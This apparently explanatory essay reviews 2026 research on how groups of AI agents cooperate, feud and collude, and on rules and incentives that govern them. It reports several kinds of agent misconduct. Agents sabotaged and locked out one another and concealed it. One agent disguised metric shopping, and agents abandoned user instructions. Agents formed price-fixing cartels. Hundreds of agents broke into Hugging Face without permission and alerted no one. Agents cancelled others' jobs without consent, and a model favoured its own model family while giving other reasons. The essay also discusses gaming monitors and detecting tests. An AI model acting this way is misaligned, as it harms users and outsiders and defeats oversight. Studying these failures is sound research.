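A purchasing agent may pass every test with a disguised prisoner's dilemma, but it also has to share files, calendars and computing time with other agents, some of them copies of itself. In 2026, several research teams observed agents doing this in realistic software environments, without listing the possible moves or assigning points to them.

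### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one piece of software and told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, and some disguised what they were doing. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop, but some conflicts stayed unresolved. Truces ended 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved.

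The 98% figure overstates how peaceable Mythos 5 was. Both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict. In some of those runs, they then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

In many of the runs that ended well, agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". The agents also repaired some of the damage, which is closer to guilt than an apology alone. But the repairs helped end a conflict that was blocking everyone's task, so an agent that felt no guilt would also have had reason to make them.

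In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to find out which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself "not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. People often accept a decision that goes against them if they agreed to the procedure, but these agents conceded on behalf of users who had never agreed to a tournament.

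### Concern for other agents

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models in seven settings for welfare regard, which they define as a tendency to consider whether one's actions will help or hurt others, out of concern for them and not because they are useful. In one setting, the agent manages a subagent whose code has attracted abusive comments. In another, the agent's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and a newcomer can't run anything unless the agent gives up some of its places. In a third, a peer posts that it is stuck on a difficult proof.

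Averaged across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard 38% of the time and the other four models between 27% and 32%. The ranking depends heavily on what counts as regard. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted anybody, but it was the most willing to give up places in the queue. Claude offered comfort more readily than practical help, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Responsibility also seemed to matter. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the models comforted a subagent they managed in 43% of cases but supported a struggling peer in only 14%. No model reported the abusive reviewer in more than 10% of its trials, although a report might have stopped the abuse.

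Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok treated other Groks worse. To find out what drove this in Claude, the researchers swapped the models' labels in a task about sharing supplies. Opus 4.8 gave resources to a GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to a real Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. It rarely mentioned the label in its explanations, usually citing efficiency when it shared with a supposed Claude and the need to focus on its own task when it refused a supposed outsider. A purchasing agent could therefore give worse terms to a supplier whose agent runs on a different model, without the supplier learning why.

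A peer's distress also strongly affected whether Opus 4.8 helped. The researchers scripted a peer's message at five levels of distress and had Opus 4.8 choose between helping and continuing its own task. It kept working when the peer seemed at most moderately distressed, and nearly always helped when the peer wrote that it was failing after hours of effort. In half of the hostile conversations between other agents, Opus 4.8 intervened less often when doing so meant leaving more of its own work undone. In the rest, the amount of work left undone made no difference.

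A model with real concern for other agents would respond in this way to their distress and to the sacrifice that helping requires. It would presumably be less affected by a label, or by whether a user calls an experiment welfare research or safety research, but Claude's conduct depended on both. Cassel and colleagues call what they measured "apparent" regard because several other dispositions could produce it. A model might share its place in the queue because training has made it helpful to whoever asks, because it assumes all the agents have the same goal, or because it avoids anything that resembles harm. The researchers observed conduct but did not look for its cause inside the model, and they had to assume that what is good for a person, such as kind words or a finished task, is good for a model.

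An agent's operator might not welcome its regard for other agents, even if that regard is genuine. The places in the queue belonged to a user with a deadline, so they were not the agent's to give away. Another agent can also write a distressed message whether or not it is in distress, which makes Claude's sympathy easy to exploit.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

When Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, the agents readily cooperated with one another, to the detriment of their customers. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise its own profit. Buyers go to the cheapest seller. Suppose the wholesale price is $10, buyers want 30 units, and three sellers all charge $14. Each sells ten units and earns $40. A seller that cuts its price to $13.90 sells all 30 and earns $117, so the others have to cut their prices too, and competition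 pushes the price towards $10.

By the third round, agents with a private channel had escaped this competition by explicitly agreeing on minimum prices. Without direct messages, agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. The matching is weaker evidence, since honest competitors selling identical goods also end up charging the same price. Collusion can be distinguished from honest competition by how far the price stays above cost. The explicit agreements are not ambiguous in this way, and they are consistent with the cartels that several Claude models formed in the vending simulation.

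In July 2026, during an internal security test at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, roughly 700 joined the attack, and some risked their own chance of success to help the group. None of them alerted a person at OpenAI. Researchers would have recorded much of this behaviour as prosocial in a public goods game.

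More cooperative agents are therefore not always better for an institution. Some companies use one model to check another's work, and a checker that cares about the agent it checks might cover for it, though Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has yet linked welfare regard to such collusion. Anderson sees a difficult trade-off for developers. Rewarding agents for shared success could teach them to abandon their own instructions for a group's, while rewarding them for beating rivals could bring more conflicts like the one over the codebase. Rewarding each agent for its contribution to a joint task gives agents a reason to exaggerate what they did.

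### When safety is everybody's job

Agents can also harm outsiders without conflict or conspiracy. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the agents share a goal and none obviously misbehaves, but teams still produce work that is less safe than that of a single agent running on the same model.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to miss. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even a program that treated nobody else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

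Either a single agent wrote the whole sepsis-detection program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders who couldn't talk to one another. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, writing a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator could not have predicted a team's behavior from how the model behaved alone, or from how its teams did on another task.

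Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points, so these three behaviours account for 84% of it.

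That figure is uncertain. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours in the transcripts, already knowing how many cases each program had missed. This could have influenced its labels, even though it had to quote evidence for them. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic.

The attempted remedies provide better evidence about the cause. The coders' narrow assignments don't fully explain the gap. The manager had given each coder a small module, and developers train agents not to stray from their assignments, but telling every coder to fix any safety problem anywhere in the program didn't close the gap. Group chats and mutual review weren't reliable either. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program worked for three of the five models, and combining this with a written safety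 specification worked for all five. Naming one person was more effective than warning everybody, much as one would expect in a human team. But the named coder was also specifically assigned to check the finished program, so clear instructions could explain the improvement as much as a sense of responsibility does.

### One agent for each user

The coders worked towards the same product, but the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) served different users and had to share something scarce. The paper compared a team, in which each user had an agent and the agents could exchange messages, with a single agent that served everybody. The table gives the average result as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

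| What the users shared | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| A clinic's calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| A queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |

In a fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

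When agents shared a computing budget, reluctance to act seems to have been a bigger problem than selfishness, even though each agent had its own user to please. Demand exceeded the budget, so somebody had to decide which jobs to drop, but most agents held back. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it, although the users whose jobs were cancelled may not have benefited.

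At the clinic, an urgent patient could be seen in time only if an agent moved somebody's routine appointment. Many agents offered the urgent patient a later day or a place on a waiting list instead. Three extra instructions, including a rule against offering these alternatives, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The agents were evidently capable of the work, but they may have been reluctant to disturb a patient who already had an appointment, or they may not have known how much the clinic wanted them to move routine appointments.

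The failures with group meals and trips arose because the agent placing the order often paid without the user's request in its context. The request had been sent to that agent in at least 94% of runs, but was in its context at payment only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers reran Opus 5's failed cases with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With no change to the agent's dispositions, 73% then succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the software.

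### Whom agents believe

Cooperation at work also depends on knowing whose word to trust. Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody had told it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

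Another experiment required agents to pool what they knew. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, and the group's private facts together favoured the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human groups make the same mistake, spending their discussions on what everyone already knows. Making agents more sceptical would help with the lying scout, but it could make them even less likely to listen to a colleague who knows something new.

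### Human failings or products of training?

Many of these failures look human. People also feud with colleagues over territory, fix prices, and ignore the quiet committee member with the important fact. Models may have inherited these faults, along with the norms, from the human writing they learn from, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they did.

The best evidence here concerns conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) put agents with private objections into group conversations, with prompts that described the group as supportive and encouraged them to fit in. GPT-4o agents conformed 86.9% of the time. They still conformed 66.1% of the time without either prompt, so the instructions weren't the only cause. Although 80% of the others privately objected, agents underestimated that share by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. People make this error too,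 and stay silent because everyone else does. The agents' conformity could have come from post-training that rewards agreeable answers as easily as from human text. Running the experiment on models before and after post-training would help separate the two.

The differences between models are harder to attribute to inheritance. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 presumably learned from much of the same human writing, yet Sonnet 4.6 usually fought over the codebase to the end, while Mythos 5 nearly always made peace. Capability or later training changed the outcome, whatever pretraining contributed.

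OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points to training as an explanation for the July incident. OpenAI allows some agents to work together during training, and it believes that others generalised from this and began communicating where they weren't supposed to. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes an analysis by the sociologist Or Rubin, who gives three possible reasons why some agents sacrificed their own tasks: a trained tendency to give in to persuasion, the many examples of solidarity in human writing, and training that rewards a group's success. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

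Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice and get in one another's way, a failure that has little to do with human nature. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. The group could complete all eight jobs only if it split suitably between the services. With two of the models, agents that all received the same number in their prompts did markedly worse than agents that each received a different one, even though they chose each service about equally often overall. Anthropic saw this on a larger scale when agents competing for a job queue submitted 2.4 million requests in one run and only 117 were accepted.

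The cause of a failure affects which remedy to try first. People have long dealt with diffusion of responsibility by putting one person in charge, and this worked on agents too, whether or not they inherited the problem from people. Human institutions offer less guidance on what to do when all the members of a group are alike, because people already bring different memories and habits to a meeting. A company that deploys nine copies of one agent may have to make them different itself.

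## Designing rules for self-interested agents or relying on their goodwill

Some of the remedies that helped teams of agents changed the rules rather than the agents' dispositions. For example, when software blocked a payment until an agent had read its messages, more users got the meals and trips they had asked for. A designer could extend this approach to everything agents do and write rules that would work even if every agent were selfish. The alternative is to rely at least partly on the agents' goodwill.

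### Supposing every agent a knave

David Hume defended the first approach for governments in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. In designing a constitution, he wrote, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Hume didn't believe that most people are knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He reasoned that people are more honest alone than in groups. Concern for their honour restrains them when they act alone, but someone who does wrong for a party can count on its approval.

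A deployed agent resembles Hume's party member because its training rewards it for pleasing the people it works for. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll task, GPT-4 usually cheated when asked to, which benefited the person who asked.

There are other reasons to design rules for self-interested agents. Cooperation rates vary widely between models, one version's behavior is a poor predictor of the next version's, and an operator can change an agent's preferences with one line in a prompt. If a rule works on selfish agents, its designers don't need to know how cooperative each agent is. Such a rule also protects cooperative agents from exploitation, which leads most of them to stop cooperating.

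Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Institutional AI*. They argue that models can acquire goals their developers didn't intend, set aside trained constraints that get in the way, and drift into collusion even when each behaves well alone. They conclude that designers should ask which environments make compliance an agent's best response, and govern deployed agents through monitoring, public rules, rewards and sanctions. The argument is strongest for collusion, because testing agents one at a time can't reveal it. It is weaker for deception, because an agent that can fool its trainers might also fool the monitor.

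### What the rules leave out

The main objection to designing rules for self-interested agents is that nobody can write complete rules. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for language-model agents. If contracts can't distinguish all the future circumstances that matter, some welfare loss remains under any common mechanism.

A simple example shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose one batch of surgical gloves in ten is suspect, and only the supplier's agent can tell which. Testing a batch costs the supplier $20 and, if the batch is suspect, saves the hospital $100. The hospital can't trace an infection back to a batch, so it can't penalise the supplier afterwards. A contract requiring a test of every batch would cost $20 per batch and save an average of $10, which is worse than no testing. Testing only the suspect batches would gain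 an average of 0.1 × ($100 − $20) = $8 per batch, but the hospital couldn't enforce a contract requiring this. An agent that valued each dollar of the hospital's at more than 20 cents of the supplier's would test the suspect batches and no others, even without a contract.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* therefore turns to prosocial agents, which weigh other people's welfare alongside their own. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Huang and colleagues made agents prosocial with a system prompt telling them to maximise the group's welfare. This is a fair way to measure what goodwill could add, but the goodwill still depends on the operator.

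### When a fine becomes a price

Rules can also weaken the goodwill that would otherwise fill their gaps, which economists call crowding out. The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child picked up at least ten minutes late. Late pickups rose over the following weeks and settled at almost twice their earlier level. They stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

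Gneezy and Rustichini considered two explanations for why parents came late more often after the centre introduced a small fine. Parents may have felt obliged to be punctual until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. They may also have been unsure how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Either way, a much larger fine would probably have reduced lateness.

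Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a different kind of control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). A worker received 120 points and decided how many to give up to an employer, who received two points for each one. Before the worker decided, the employer could impose a minimum. A selfish worker gives nothing if free to choose and exactly the minimum otherwise, so the employer of a selfish worker should always impose one.

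| Minimum available to the employer | Average given when the employer left the worker free | Average given when the employer imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The weakest control did the most damage because it offended workers without forcing them to give much. The usual size of this effect is uncertain. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 several times and reported mostly small hidden costs in 2012.

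In *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles argues from experiments like these that incentives and conscience interact, whereas policy makers often assume that a fine simply adds to the effect of conscience. People infer from an incentive what its designer thinks of them and whether they are making a purchase or meeting an obligation. Bowles adds that people who live for long enough under incentives designed for knaves may learn to be more selfish. He doesn't oppose incentives as such. In 2002, Ireland combined a small tax on plastic bags with a publicity campaign, and bag use fell by more than 90%.

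### Would a fine have this effect on an agent?

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) come closest to testing this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They had 12 models act as a company's purchasing agent, told them to care about cost and delivery times, and asked them to buy toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked the environmental certificate that a state regulation required for purchases of this size. The cheapest supplier with a certificate charged $5,200.

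The researchers phrased the regulation as a command in some prompts and as a neutral statement in others. In some prompts, they also added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier, in percent.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Statement, no fine | Statement, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |
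| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 | 68 |

Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the fine turned a prohibition into a calculation, as in Haifa. When the regulation was a command, however, five of the 12 models complied just as often with the small fine as without it, so they overstate the result when they write that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in all the models. Each figure comes from at most 25 answers, so small differences mean little.

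The large drops may have a cause other than crowding out. The fine equalled the $2,400 that the company saved by breaking the rule, so breaking it paid unless an audit was certain. An agent that knew only about the regulation might have expected frequent audits or a heavier penalty. The prompt introduced the fine and the low chance of an audit together, and the low chance could explain the whole drop. In a better test, every agent would learn that audits are unlikely, and only half would learn about the fine. Gemini's behaviour fits a calculation of risk, since it followed the command every time when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

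Teo's public goods games offer a rough test of whether the name of a penalty alone changes what agents contribute. If a "fee" sounds like a price, agents should contribute less when the penalty is called a "fee" than when it is called a "punishment". Three of the four Qwen models tested contributed less, by 1.3 to 3 tokens in the final round, but the fourth contributed 3.5 tokens more, so the name made no consistent difference.

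It is also unclear whether incentives motivate models as they do people. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes, such as saving lives in various countries. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose winning entry would bring about one of those outcomes. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome to that done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because a plain appeal to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), offering money to a small Mistral model or threatening it with punishment lowered its performance by about 2%.

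These results are compatible with the purchasing experiment if agents treat a fine as one of their operator's costs. A reward for the model itself may have no effect, while a fine on the company changes which supplier is cheapest. Such an agent can still treat a duty as a price, though not because it has been offended. Parents in Haifa kept coming late after the fine was removed, but the effect on an agent should end when the operator deletes the fine from the prompt, unless the agent has a memory or a developer trains on its past decisions.

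Nobody seems to have run Falk and Kosfeld's experiment with language models, so we don't know whether an agent would give less to an employer who imposed a minimum.

### A hundred cheats or one

Checking is often too expensive to replace goodwill. Suppose an institution has a hundred members, each of whom would cause a loss of 5 by cheating. Assume for now that checking a member costs 1 and always reveals cheating in time to prevent the loss.

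If the 100 members are people who each have an independent 10% chance of cheating, the expected loss is 100 × 0.1 × 5 = 50. Checking everyone would cost 100, twice as much as it would save. Suppose instead that the members are all agents running on one model, with a 10% chance that the model leads all of them to cheat. The expected loss is still 0.1 × 500 = 50, but the actual loss is either 500 or nothing.

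| | A hundred people | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 15 | 150 |
| Chance of losing more than 100 | under 1% | 10% |
| Expected saving from the first check | 0.5 | 50 |

With people, the institution can skip the checks, keep a reserve of 100 and accept some cheating. That reserve would be far too small for agents that share a model, in the one case where the institution needed it. But checking these agents is well worth doing, because one check shows what all hundred will do.

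Real checks are less reliable. If each had only a one-in-five chance of exposing a cheating model, it would be worth making 11 checks, and together they would catch it 91% of the time. This assumes that the checks fail independently. But a model that behaves well whenever it detects a check would pass all 11, and a checker running on the same model might miss the same faults every time. Törnberg warns that agents that appear independent may share systematic errors, and suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

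The institution could also divide the work among five models with 20 agents each. If each model had an independent 10% chance of cheating, the expected loss would still be 50, but the chance of losing 500 would fall from one in ten to one in 100,000. The chance of losing at least 100 would rise from 10% to 41%. An institution that can survive a loss of 100 but not one of 500 should prefer to divide the work, provided the models' faults are independent.

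Average penalties can mislead in the same way as average losses. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 deters as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5, because the expected fine is 1 in both cases. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared such combinations in audits during a model's training. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, partly because a few answers with enormous fines dominated the adjustments to the model. That problem wouldn't affect an agent that only reads about a fine in its prompt.

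### The same agents under different rules

Rules can matter a great deal even when nobody can cheat. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) placed four buyers and four sellers in a market and varied only the trading rules. The buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with total gains of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Four models each played ten markets of five periods under every rule.

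| Rule | Share of possible gains (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: software matches sealed bids and asks | 88.6 | 64–100 |
| Double auction: agents accept or post offers in turn | 71.5 | 35–89 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 55–75 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 51–86 |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 56.4 | 33–81 |

The call market did best because agents only had to state a price, and software matched buyers with sellers. In random pairs, agents often failed to trade. The rules also determined who gained. Buyers got 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14% when buyers did, so these agents weren't simply applying a fixed idea of a fair split.

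Gode and Sunder's random traders did far better in their double auction than these models did, but those traders could keep making offers, while Chupilkin's agents acted only once per period. The best rule also depended on the model, so a designer who tested one model could easily choose the wrong rules for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured every possible gain in the call market but only 35% in the double auction, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 81%.

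Other experiments compare rules meant to stop selfish agents from exploiting one another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Players could agree on a contract, for example that anyone who defects on a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator would then yield 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector 2 instead of 0, so even a selfish player should cooperate. Alternatively, players could let a mediator choose for them. A well-designed mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does, so neither gains by refusing to delegate.

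*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* tested similar rules on 18 selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents that bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Traders could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing, and the researchers gradually added up to 16 programs that always did. The table compares the two experiments.

| Rule | Tewolde and colleagues: share of the gain from full cooperation (%) | Barter market: honest agents' earnings compared with no added rule (%) |
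|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 7 | 0 |
| Mediator | 70 | +29 |
| Contracts | 80 | −7 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59 | not tested separately |
| Records of past conduct | 23–32 | −9 |
| Freedom to drop and add partners | not tested | +12 |
| Software that monitors and fines | not tested | +7 |
| Court that charges for complaints | not tested | −30 |
| Voluntary punishment at one's own expense | not tested | −43 |

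Contracts worked best in one experiment but did slightly worse than having no mechanism in the other. In the barter market, agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each trade, and they often rejected the contracts or let them expire. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without contracts. The mediator was free, took one step to use and was designed to be honest, which may not be true of real mediators.

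The barter results come from one run per rule, so the smaller differences may be chance. In a later test of the mediator, replacing the simple cheats with agents told to sabotage the market raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, a change about as large as the mediator's lead over the next-best rule. The most effective sabotage cut earnings by 13%. It combined bait offers with messages that cited genuine trades and attributed them to invented bad motives, which honest agents couldn't disprove.

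Contracts also divided the gains unequally in Tewolde and colleagues' games. A version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114% of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too accommodating, earned 56%. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned more, cooperation rose to 90–100% under contracts, mediation and repeated play. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, which had no such rules, the same kind of selection worked against group-minded agents. Together, these results are some of the best evidence for designing rules with selfish agents in mind.

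### A prohibition with and without enforcement

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested Pierucci's framework on a market where two firms decide how much of several goods to produce. The firms can collude by dividing the goods between them. One group of agents had no restrictions, another had a written ban on collusion in its prompt, and a third faced software that monitored the market. The software issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35% to 75% to 100% of a round's profit, and it could suspend a firm that kept colluding.

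Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without restrictions, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. Fines were frequent under enforcement, with 427 issued in 90 runs.

The monitor looked for concentration and specialisation, the same signs the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents may therefore have learned to avoid those signs while restraining competition in ways that neither the monitor nor the researchers would notice. The paper acknowledges that agents could game the fixed thresholds.

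These fines helped, while the small fine in the purchasing experiment often did harm. The difference makes sense given how well each rule worked without a fine. Ten of the 12 purchasing models always obeyed a command that mentioned no penalty, so a fine could only make them obey less often. The written ban on collusion had almost no effect, so there was little goodwill for the fines to crowd out, and those fines were also large and frequent.

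### Rules first, goodwill for the rest

A designer can combine the two approaches by writing rules that work even if agents are selfish and relying on goodwill only for what the rules don't cover. For instance, the hospital's contract could fix prices, deliveries and penalties for default, while the hospital trusts the supplier's agent to test suspect gloves. If the agent were selfish, the hospital would lose those tests but be no worse off than under the best contract it could have enforced. This seems the most defensible position, but it also has difficulties.

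Good rules make it harder for a designer to learn whether agents have goodwill. Under a contract that makes cooperation pay, selfish and considerate agents behave alike, so even years of good conduct tell the designer little about what an agent will do in situations the contract doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues propose measuring dispositions separately, in games and simulated institutions, before anyone deploys an agent. Under their proposal, certification would lapse when the model, system prompt, tools or field of use changed, and regulators would treat software that detects the tests as they treat devices that cheat on emissions tests. The proposal is sensible, though frequent updates would make it expensive, and behavior in games only imperfectly predicts behavior elsewhere.

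Rules might also damage the goodwill they are supposed to leave room for. Okamoto and colleagues advise operators to omit the size of fines from the prompts of models such as Gemini 3 Flash. That may help with an agent that knows only what its prompt contains, but an agent with a search tool can look up the law. It is safer to avoid small, unlikely fines, since a command with one worked much worse on Gemini than a command with no fine or with a large, likely one.

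*When Transparency Backfires* reports that some measures intended to protect cooperation undermined it. Some rules also have to restrain goodwill, because agents that are considerate towards each other may fix prices at their customers' expense.

Finally, goodwill tends to fail under pressures that are common at work. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline and the fine was small, none of the 12 purchasing models complied with the neutrally worded regulation more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to a person. This takes time when the company has the least to spare, so the company would have to make the rule before the first emergency and bar employees from waiving it.

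## Which human institutions would carry over to agents

Hospitals buy through auctions, share water with their neighbours, publish research, sign contracts and employ teams. Agents could take part in all of these, but each relies on a different motive, and some motives are easier to replace than others.

### Auctions and markets

Markets need little goodwill, and in one respect agents are better suited to them than people are. Many markets work best when participants report honestly what they want. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bid does better than exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. People often bid more. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that GPT-5 Mini, a small reasoning model, bid almost exactly the theoretically optimal amount. Most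 of the older models they tested bid too little.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied markets that match applicants to places, such as pupils to schools. Under a rule called deferred acceptance, schools hold places provisionally while rejected applicants try their next choice, so no applicant gains by submitting a false ranking. Agents submitted honest rankings about 95% of the time, versus about 55% for people in similar markets. Agents often misreported under a different rule, which rewards strategic rankings, and many got better places by doing so. Their honesty under deferred acceptance therefore looks like well-informed self-interest, and such a market needs no other motive for honesty.

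Hoshino and colleagues warn that agents may exploit loopholes that people overlook, but their evidence is mixed. Under a third rule, which applicants can sometimes game, agents were less honest than under deferred acceptance (87%) but more honest than people (about 70%). The agents' false rankings also often backfired.

An auction rule that rewards honesty doesn't guarantee honest bids from every model. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 trials of one auction, while a smaller Llama model did so only once. The smaller model's bids were still close enough to its true value that the outcome was efficient every time. Competition would probably fail before honesty does, since agents selling the same product have repeatedly fixed prices. A market for agents would need monitoring and fines for collusion more than it would need kinder agents.

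### Self-governed commons

The fisheries and forests that Ostrom studied rely on users who hold back when others do and who will sanction neighbours who don't. Language-model agents often lack this restraint. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that in GovSim, a simulation of shared resources, most groups of agents failed to preserve the resource they shared.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a version of GovSim write their own laws as short programs and vote on them. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round. When fish were plentiful, groups got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs with self-government and 52.5% of runs without it, though this difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons.

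In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents. Self-government raised survival from zero to only 2.5%. The agents often proposed expelling someone, but a law passed just 1.6% of the time when its preview named the agent it would expel. Rehm then put different forms of one law to a vote. The law passed 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when it would expel someone in a future crisis.

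Expulsion is a hard test, because the communities Ostrom studied start with much smaller penalties. People, too, might vote against expelling a named neighbour. Still, the results suggest that agents should agree on penalties before anyone knows who will face them. A reserve can make the hardest votes unnecessary. When the group started with 100 units in a shared treasury, survival in the harshest version rose to 27.5%, and nearly all the successful groups kept all five members.

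### Peer review

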